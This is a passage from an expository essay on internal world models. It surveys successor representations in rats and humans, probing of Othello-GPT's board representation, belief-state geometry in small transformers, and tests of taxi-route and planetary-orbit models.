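Here *I* is the table with 1 for each place paired with itself and 0 everywhere else. It counts the rat's present position as a visit. The last step is the matrix version of 1 + *x* + *x*² + … = 1/(1 − *x*).

Take a one-way corridor in which the rat always goes from A to B to C, and then leaves. With γ = 0.5, the table M is:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
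|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each entry in a place's row by the reward at the corresponding location and adding up the results gives the reward the rat can expect from that place. If C has food worth 8, then A is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 and B is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. If the food moves to B, A is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 and C is worth nothing. The rat can use the new values as soon as it learns where the food is, because M has not changed. The same would be true if it had explored the corridor before there was any food in it, as Tolman's rats had explored their maze. If it had stored only the value of each place, it would have to walk the corridor again to correct the value of A.

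Now suppose the food stays at C, but someone locks a door between B and C. A rat at B can learn this and change B's entry for C to 0. But A's row still contains 0.25 for C, so A seems to be worth 2 although the rat can no longer reach the food. In the learning rule that Stachenfeld and colleagues use, a place's row changes only when the rat leaves that place and compares what it expected with what the next place's row predicts. If each walk from A to B corrects a tenth of the error, A's entry for C falls to 0.225 after one walk and is still about 0.09 after ten. A rat that stored T could change a single entry and recalculate M, but this would take more work when it had to choose.

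Even moving a reward can lead to wrong values, because M depends on the rat's old policy. If a rat always turns left at a fork, the row for the fork has a 0 for the right-hand arm, so food placed there adds nothing to the fork's value. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an animal should keep making some random choices until it is very sure of the best path.

In their theory, each column of M describes a place cell. The cell for C fires weakly at A, more at B and most at C, so its place field stretches back towards the start of the corridor. Researchers had already seen place fields stretch backwards in rats that repeatedly ran the same way along a track. A cell that responded only to the rat's distance from C would not show this stretching.

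Stachenfeld and colleagues treat grid cells as a compressed summary of M. Walls limit where the rat can go next, so they change M and therefore the grid. In simulations, the grid patterns in the two halves of a trapezoid differed more than those in the two halves of a square, as Krupic and colleagues had found. *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events* (Ekman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) reports successor-like activity in the human hippocampus and visual cortex after people had repeatedly seen four items in a fixed order.

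### Moved rewards and changed paths in people

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested whether people adapt more easily to a moved reward than to a changed path. In each game, 58 people learned two sequences of three pictures, which ended in different rewards. They then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence. In some games the two rewards had changed places, while in others the middle pictures now led to each other's final pictures. Either change reversed which first picture led to the better reward, but people had to infer this.

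Someone who stored only the value of each picture would not adjust to either change, and someone who stored the individual links would adjust equally well to both. Someone who stored a successor representation would adjust to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped links. The participants changed their preferences more after the rewards had swapped, but they also changed them somewhat after the links had swapped, and took longer to answer. A successor representation alone cannot explain this, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine it with step-by-step calculation.

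A second experiment tested whether people learn about rewards more easily than about links. In it, 88 people moved through the rooms of a virtual castle. In one condition the links stayed the same, but a large new reward changed the best choice in a later room. The participants had to learn only about a reward, but any stored expectations for the first room would now be wrong, because they were based on the old choice. People adjusted less often than when a reward change didn't affect the later choices, and about as often as when the links changed. This is good evidence that people store expectations several steps ahead, although it doesn't show that they store them in the hippocampus.

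Sequences like those in Pfeiffer and Foster's rats might help to correct such expectations. If a resting rat's place cells repeatedly ran from A to B, the learning rule could lower A's entry for C without the rat walking that route. Momennejad and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

### Locked doors

Some of the evidence for the theory came from experiments in which a barrier changed nearby place fields. But a barrier adds a wall as well as blocking a path, so the place cells might have been responding to the wall. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues therefore changed the paths without changing the walls (*Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, 2021). Five rats searched for food in four identical boxes, arranged in a square and joined by swinging doors. The researchers could lock a door in one direction or both without changing how it looked.

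The rats soon pushed less on the locked doors. If their place cells represented expected visits, the firing near those doors should also have changed, because the rats could no longer go straight through. The researchers found no such change, even within 25 centimetres of the doors, in the 261 place cells recorded with one door locked both ways or the 161 recorded with every door locked one way. In the tests with one locked door, only 13 cells changed in a way that could have reflected the lock, which was no more than had changed between two sessions with every door open.

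The theory also fits some findings poorly. It correctly predicts that place fields will cluster around a hidden platform where a swimming rat can rest, but it predicts that those fields will be larger than others, and they were not. In rectangular rooms, it allows a grid to have different spacing along the two walls, while real grids usually have about the same spacing in every direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues think that extra constraints on the grid cells could remove the second mismatch.

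The locked doors are a more serious problem because the rats' behaviour shows that they had learned which ways were open. Duvelle and colleagues conclude that the place cells they recorded map locations but do not explicitly include the connections between them. The rats must have stored those connections in some other way, perhaps in another part of the brain or in the order in which place cells fire.

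## Small networks that learn hidden states: Othello and a three-state process

A researcher can record only a small sample of a rat's brain cells at once, but can read and change every number inside an artificial network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this access to test whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves forms an internal model of the board. Their experiment started a line of research that now covers many networks and several kinds of hidden state.

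The researchers chose Othello, a two-player game that starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. A player must place a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black has a disc on C4 and White has one on D4, Black can play on an empty E4, and the disc on D4 turns black. Discs can change colour many times, so the colour of one square may depend on much of the game so far.

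The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers, or stages of calculation. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares, without a board, colours or rules. The square names were arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to D4. At each move in the list, every layer produces 512 numbers, which make up the network's activity at that point.

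After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues trained the network on games that never used one of Othello's four possible opening moves.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes, which are simple models that use the network's activity to predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe only multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds up the results. In the best layer, linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, while probes with one extra stage of calculation were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

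The list of moves shows which squares have discs on them, and even an untrained network passes on some of that information, so Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random weights for comparison. Both kinds of probe were wrong about 26% of the time on that network, so most of the success of the more complex probes came from what the trained network had learned.

A probe might still read the board from activity that has no effect on the predictions. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the activity until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In the example above, if D4 changes from white to black, E4 should stop being a likely move for Black, unless another line makes it legal. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise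 partly restored the disc's original colour.

Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 mistakes, counting both legal squares it left out and illegal squares it included. If its predictions had not changed, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board and doesn't just look up positions it has seen before.

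### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with only 75% for linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white.

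A short calculation shows why. Suppose the activity contains one signal for "mine" or "yours" and another for whose turn it is, and a linear probe gives each signal a score. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. The scores for these two cases add up to

mine + yours + Black's turn + White's turn.

The scores for the two white cases add up to the same total as those for the two black cases, so no choice of scores can put both black cases above both white ones.

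The "mine" and "yours" code preserves what matters for predicting legal moves. If we swap the colours of all the discs and also swap whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. The code merges these two positions into one, and because they also lead to matching positions after every move, the merger satisfies the homomorphism condition from the clock example. A more complex probe can still recover the colours from the network. Under the "mine" and "yours" code, a corner disc switches between the two labels every turn, even though it can never be flipped.

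With this code, Nanda and colleagues could alter a square by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activity in each layer, and the predictions again matched the altered board. They found that the network doesn't always need the complete board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so simpler clues could be enough. Changing the board code late in the game still changed the predictions, so the network probably combines the two methods.

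### What a successful probe leaves open

The list of moves determines the board, and a short program can compute it. A powerful enough probe could therefore compute the board from the list alone, without a trained network. Success with a linear probe is better evidence that the network represents the board than success with a complicated one, because a linear probe can do little of that computation itself.

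A probe also detects only what researchers train it to detect. Someone who tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network had no simple code for the board. Separate probes for the 64 squares can't show whether "mine" on C4 has anything in common with "mine" on D4. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the codes for different squares share structure, with squares and colours represented as distinct concepts.

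The largest gap concerns change. An album with a photograph of every position in a game contains all the boards but none of the rules that lead from one to the next. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. With all the random games as training data, each of them chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, and the features they had learned were very similar once a linear transformation had lined them up. But when the models had to produce two moves at a time, their error rates rose to between about 3% and 6%. A network with a sound board and a sound way of updating it should have had little trouble with the second move. (Researchers have also tested Othello networks by training them on a new task and seeing what they assume about it.)

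### One board or a bag of rules?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) challenged the idea that the network works out the board by any general method. It describes a neuron that becomes active when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes the codes for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct the result, and it doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

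They also found 610 neurons that each recognise, almost without error, patterns that make one particular move legal. A person covers all 1,036 such patterns in Othello with the single rule about trapping discs in a line. With 25 million adjustable numbers and 20 million training games, Othello-GPT had much less need than Hayek's organism to economise by grouping cases.

Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post doubted that a transformer could work out the board very differently from the way the post described. A person updates the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out about earlier moves, so the finished board from the previous move isn't ready in time to be used for the current one. One commenter added that an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series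 of local checks, and that it would look like a mass of unrelated rules if a machine carried out all the checks at once.

Later work supports part of the challenge. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each neuron by a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one way of making a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions something else kept the probability from falling that far.

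OthelloGPT may also use a more general process to track the board. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) describes how the network copies the colour of each square from earlier moves, and regards the findings as mild evidence against the idea that it relies on a collection of separate rules held in single neurons.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps more than one copy of the board. A linear probe on layer 5 identified the state of a square with 99.4% accuracy. They then removed from the activity everything this probe used and trained a new probe, which was 33% accurate, no better than picking one of the three states at random. That layer therefore has no second linear copy. The best reading of these results is that the network uses many local rules, rather than a compact Othello program, and that these rules read from and write to one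 shared board.

### Scrambled labels and rival rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two versions of the game at once. In one experiment, the versions had the same rules but different labels, so the label for C4 in one might stand for a distant square in the other. The codes for the two boards initially had a similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random codes rotated to fit as well as possible. The two internal boards are therefore close to isomorphic. As with the fly's compass, the code's location is arbitrary as long as the relations within it are preserved.

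One variant of Othello in a second experiment flips only the outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same list of moves can be legal in both the variant and ordinary Othello but produce different boards. The best prediction of the next move then has to combine both possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability that the game is ordinary Othello is 0.75, and a move is one of ten legal moves there but illegal in the variant, the move's probability should be 0.75 × 1/10 = 7.5%.

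In this case, the network tracked both boards, using separate codes mainly for the squares where they were likely to differ. From layer 5 on, a probe could recover the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy. When Chawla and colleagues altered the activity that distinguishes the games to favour one game, the network's predictions shifted towards that game's moves.

A third game removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Of 20 million random games played this way, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. For longer move sequences that were legal in both games, probes read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the disc-removal board with only 67%. The network's representation of the board for the very unlikely game had decayed, although the moves were still legal under its rules.

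### Updating a belief

In ordinary Othello, the moves determine the board, so a perfect observer always knows its state. Most hidden states can't be inferred with such certainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences that never fully reveal the state of the process that generates them.

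The main example is a process with three hidden states that produces the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90%, or moves to either of the other two with probability 5% each. It then produces a letter. State 1 produces A 85% of the time, state 2 produces B 85% of the time, and state 3 produces C 85% of the time. In each state, the other two letters each appear 7.5% of the time.

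Someone who knows these rules but sees only the letters can keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state after everything seen so far. Bayes' rule shows how to update it. Let b(*i*) be the present probability of state *i*, and let P(*x*, *j* | *i*) be the probability that the process moves from *i* to *j* and produces the letter *x*. The new probability of state *j* is

b′(*j*) = (the sum of b(*i*) · P(*x*, *j* | *i*) over all states *i*) / P(*x*),

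where P(*x*) is the total probability of seeing that letter.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third for each state and sees an A. The belief becomes 85% for state 1 and 7.5% for each of the others. Before the next letter, the process may change state. The probability of state 1 is now 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and each of the others has 0.11375. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies each of these by the chance that the state would produce a B, then divides by the total:

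| Hidden state | Before the letter | Chance of B | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7725 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.11375 | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.11375 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.163 | 1 |

State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still counts in favour of state 1. If the letters had come in the opposite order, the figures for states 1 and 2 would be swapped.

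### A figure inside a triangle

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and at the centre all three states are equally likely.

Suppose an observer is certain of the current state and then sees an A. If the state was 1, the new belief in state 1 is 99%. If it was 2 or 3, the new belief in state 1 is 37%. If the observer was uncertain, the new belief in state 1 falls between these values, so an A moves the whole triangle into a smaller one near the first corner. B and C do the same at the other two corners. After two letters there are nine still smaller triangles, after three there are 27, and they partly overlap. If this continues forever, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a figure that contains distorted copies of itself at every scale. The centre isn't part of it, because after any letter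 the belief in one of the states is at least 37%.

Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in a transformer with four layers and 64 numbers in each. They ran it on every possible sequence of up to ten letters and fitted a linear map from its final activity to the ideal observer's beliefs. The fractal appeared with a mean squared error of 0.0004, a typical error of about two percentage points.

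Shai and colleagues checked whether the figure could simply be a result of the linear map having 64 numbers to work with. When they shuffled the beliefs, pairing each sequence with another's belief, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. They also fitted the map on only 20% of the data, and it worked about as well on the remaining 80%. The figure emerged gradually during training.

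### The observer's uncertainty

The network's activity spreads over a complicated set of points because it follows what an observer could infer about the process. An exact copy of the process would always be in one of three states. An observer can hold the same belief about two runs that are in different states, or different beliefs about two runs that are in the same state. The network's activity matches how an ideal observer's beliefs change from one step to the next, so it can't be a homomorphic image of the process itself. Similarly, Wentworth's gardener had to remember a chance of frost.

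The network might have learned only the probabilities of the next letter, which in this example correspond closely to the beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which produces two random digits, each 0 or 1, and then a third that is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ. An observer who knows that the first digit has just appeared will consider 0 and 1 equally likely for the second, whatever the first was, but has to remember the first digit to predict the third.

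The network represented such cases differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activity of all the layers to see them.

The evidence is weaker than for Othello in one respect, because Shai and colleagues did not change a belief inside the network to see whether its predictions changed to match. They also note that they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updates. The three-digit task doesn't strictly require a linear code for the beliefs, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves it perfectly without one.

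### Larger networks and less tidy data

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer builds these beliefs. It interprets attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier items, as moving information within the triangle. The same figure appears in recurrent networks, which update a single internal state after each item, so it doesn't depend on the transformer's design.

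*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the finding to large language models that receive a sequence from a hidden process in their input. It compares them with a shortcut that uses only the last few items. The comparison is necessary because such a shortcut can predict well without any belief state.

All these networks receive data from a process without affecting it, whereas an animal's actions affect what it sees next. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that act on one another and whose beliefs depend on past actions and perceptions. Each agent's belief state is a component of the group's belief state.

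Natural text has no known hidden states to compare with a network's activity, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an experiment that adds a hidden variable. The variable had eight states arranged in a ring and influenced the text that one network wrote. A second network was trained on that text. A linear map could recover an observer's beliefs about the variable from the second network's activity, though the recovered beliefs were noisier than the ideal ones. A control network trained on text in which the eight states appeared just as often came within about 0.08 of the same R². Given enough words from one state, it could identify that state without having learned how one state leads to another. Most of a good match can therefore come from recognising the present state, and only the remaining 0.08 is evidence that the second network had learned how the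 states change.

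## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: good prediction without a coherent model

A probe shows whether someone can read the present state from a network's activity. Another way to test for an internal model is to check whether the network's predictions are consistent with one another, without looking at its activity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with taxi journeys through Manhattan.

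The training data were generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route listed the starting intersection and the destination, then a compass direction for every street along the way. Three transformers were trained only on these lists. To identify legal turns, a network had to track the taxi's position on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that would be the shortest in varying traffic, and the third from 91 million random walks.

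All three networks did well by the usual standards. Given new pairs of start and destination, each produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

### Same place, same future

Legal moves can be easy to choose. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The positions differ mainly in which longer sequences of moves they allow. For example, a column with room for three more discs differs from an emptier one only when a sequence puts a fourth disc in that column.

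The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination allow exactly the same continuations. The compression score measures how far this holds for the network, which counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Routes that lead to different intersections should allow different continuations, and two distinction scores measure how well the network reproduces these differences. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces.

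| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different places almost perfectly, but its predictions for the same place often varied with the route the taxi had taken to get there. This is like predicting that the clock will show a different time if its hand moves one hour and then two instead of two hours and then one.

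Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 journeys that this network generated. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could explain a turn. This map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they took perfect directions and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from those directions was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

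Finally, they forced the taxi to make detours. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's choices, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network's share was still 97% with half its choices replaced and 74% with three-quarters replaced. It fell to 51% when three-quarters were replaced with the legal turn the network had rated least likely.

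The shortest-route network had never seen a taxi recover from a wrong turn, so its collapse isn't very surprising. Othello networks showed the same pattern. One trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced it to make unusual moves.

### Inside the random-walk network

Some of the trouble came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network on the random walks six times instead of once. Compression rose to 0.65, and 85% of journeys stayed valid when random turns replaced three-quarters of the network's choices. They also trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, which encourages it to summarise the route in a form it can update.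 That network scored 0.71 and 95% on the same measures, and its map had few false streets, most of them local. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from training a network to predict several turns at once, but Teoh and colleagues found no such gain.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the original random-walk network and concluded that its map is highly faithful. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then changed the network's representation of the taxi's location by subtracting the code for its real intersection and adding the code for one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that led from the new location to the destination. It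 chose that turn in 8% of cases when they used the codes of random intersections, and never when they left the activity unchanged.

They also tested whether the network knows where each street leads, which corresponds to the rule next′ in the clock example. They inserted the code for one intersection, followed it with a direction, and checked which intersection's code grew most. That intersection was the correct neighbour for 77% of the streets. A separate code represents the direction of the destination. When they removed this code, nearly all the network's turns were still legal, but it reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%.

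In their view, the network makes illegal turns because it has a good map but loses its place on it. It has to fit the codes for about 4,500 intersections into 1,600 numbers, so the codes overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's signal stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only there. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up about 0.1% of ordinary journeys but 5.4% of the map test, where they accounted for 57% of the journeys that left the real streets.

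The compression scores have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct intersection from the network after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that had failed the test. The network represented the two routes as reaching the same place, but the long continuations led it into situations that were rare in its training.

This is strong evidence that the network has a map and uses it. But about a quarter of the streets failed the neighbour test, and when the researchers kept strengthening the code for the correct intersection, compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Errors in tracking the current intersection therefore explain only part of the problem. The original conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. Only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17% in the one trained on varying traffic met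 the standard that 99.6% met in the random-walk network.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network might have a good map and still not rely on it when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. (A foundation model is a network that people train on a large amount of data and then adapt to other tasks.) A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from examples in one way rather than another. For example, someone who knows Manhattan and learns that parking is free at a certain corner will expect it to be free there whichever way they arrive.

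The test works as follows:

1. Give each true state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Retrain the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Have the network label other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, until there are 100 retrained versions.

One score measures whether the network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and the other measures whether it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different states.

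One of the test problems involves moving along a line of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and take four lists of calls:

- A: right (ends on pad 2)
- B: right, right, left (ends on pad 2)
- C: right, right (ends on pad 3)
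- D: right, stay, right (ends on pad 3)

There are four ways to label the two pads. After retraining, an imaginary network might answer like this:

| Label of pad 2 | Label of pad 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To respect the states, A must match B and C must match D in every row, which makes eight comparisons. The answers match in six, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75.

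To see whether the network distinguishes the states, we compare each of A and B with each of C and D, which makes four comparisons in each row and 16 in all. The answers differ in two comparisons in the first row, two in the second and none in the others, so the score is 4/16 = 0.25. A perfect network would get 0.5, because the two pads have the same label half the time.

A network that answered 1 to everything would score perfectly for respecting the states but 0 for distinguishing them, so the test needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

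### Lily pads and Othello boards

Networks scored well with two or three pads, but worse as the row got longer. With five pads, a transformer always chose a legal move, yet it scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

In Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict Othello moves did not make the network rely more on the state of the board when it generalised. But the training did help with real tasks. When the researchers retrained both networks to judge which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the other only 75%. Across the different types of network, better scores tended to go with better results on such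 tasks, but the scores miss some of what a network gains from training.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks partly grouped states by which moves were legal. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 if their legal moves differed and 0.46 if they were the same. When the researchers retrained networks to write out the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed the right moves.

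A network must have learned more than this grouping. On five lily pads, the grouping would merge pads 2, 3 and 4, because the frog can go either way from each of them. But a jump left from pad 2 takes the frog to pad 1, where it can't go left again, while a jump left from pad 3 takes it to pad 2, where it can. The grouping therefore fails the homomorphism condition in the same way as splitting the clock at five. A network that kept only the group would soon get the legal moves wrong, and these networks didn't. They must work out the position more precisely at some stage, even if they make little use of it when they learn a new task from a few examples.

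Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. In this network the grouping is somewhat useful, because if the network mistakes one such intersection for another, its next turn will probably still be legal, and it can use its record of earlier positions to recover its location.

### Five laws of gravity

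The most striking results in the 2025 study concern planets. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

F = G · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers cannonballs and tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also pick up Newton's law.

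The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded each body's position at regular intervals. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own label. A transformer learned to predict the next label, and its predictions fitted the true positions with an R² above 0.9999.

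The researchers then retrained the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also retrained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · *m*₁)), and three did not contain the distance. When a simple prediction method received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

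A search of this kind returns some formula even if the predictions are mostly error, so its results don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity. The comparison was also uneven because the simple method was given the masses, while the network could hardly infer a light planet's mass from the positions, since that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path. Vafa and colleagues tried to make up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the retraining.

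The direction of the force is a fairer test because the force on a planet always points towards its star, whatever their masses. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) retrained a similar network on 25 forces per orbit and compared the directions it predicted with the true ones. The average cosine of the angle between them was 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The network had not learned even this simple part of Newton's law in a form it could easily reuse.

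### Bins, noise and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of the orbit experiment was to blame, and suggest three changes.

The first concerns the bins. At the start of training, the labels of neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those of bins at opposite ends of the range, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues compared the codes that the trained network had learned for the bins with the true coordinates. The best linear fit had an R² of only 0.86 and turned a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud. A network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it represents distance inaccurately. However, since this network predicts positions so accurately, it may hold better coordinates in a form that a linear fit misses. Using fewer bins improves the fit but makes the predictions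 coarser, so Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

Ordinary numbers cause another problem. When the network predicts many steps ahead, it treats its own predictions as past positions, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random errors to the past positions during training taught the network to cope with them. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted better from ordinary numbers than from bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

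Even then the network did not settle on Newton's approach until Liu and colleagues limited how much of the past it could see. Two positions are enough to predict the next one, if the interval Δ*t* between them is short:

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues chose units in which the acceleration is 1/*r*² and used an interval of 0.2. Suppose a planet circling at distance 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one interval earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration of 1 towards the sun reduces the first coordinate by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, giving (0.980, 0.199), which matches the planet's actual next position to three decimal places.

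A network that sees only two positions has to supply the acceleration itself. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse:

| Positions the network could see | Fit to the force (R²) | Fit to the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network computed forces, as Newton did, when its input covered a short stretch of the planet's past, and fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when its input covered a long one.

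The result depends on a simpler simulated world than the earlier study's. Liu and colleagues fixed the sun at the centre and gave it the same mass in every example, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, two positions would not be enough, because a planet can pass through the same two points near a heavy star or a light one. The network would need at least a third position to determine how sharply the path bends. The evidence also comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the force or the ellipse to make its predictions, or that it would do well if retrained on a new task.

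Christou and colleagues kept the 7,000 bins but gave the network each planet's position relative to its star, and trained it to predict how its internal state for that planet would change from one moment to the next. After retraining on forces, the average cosine rose from 0.34 to 0.54, still far from Newton's law. These figures come from a single training run.

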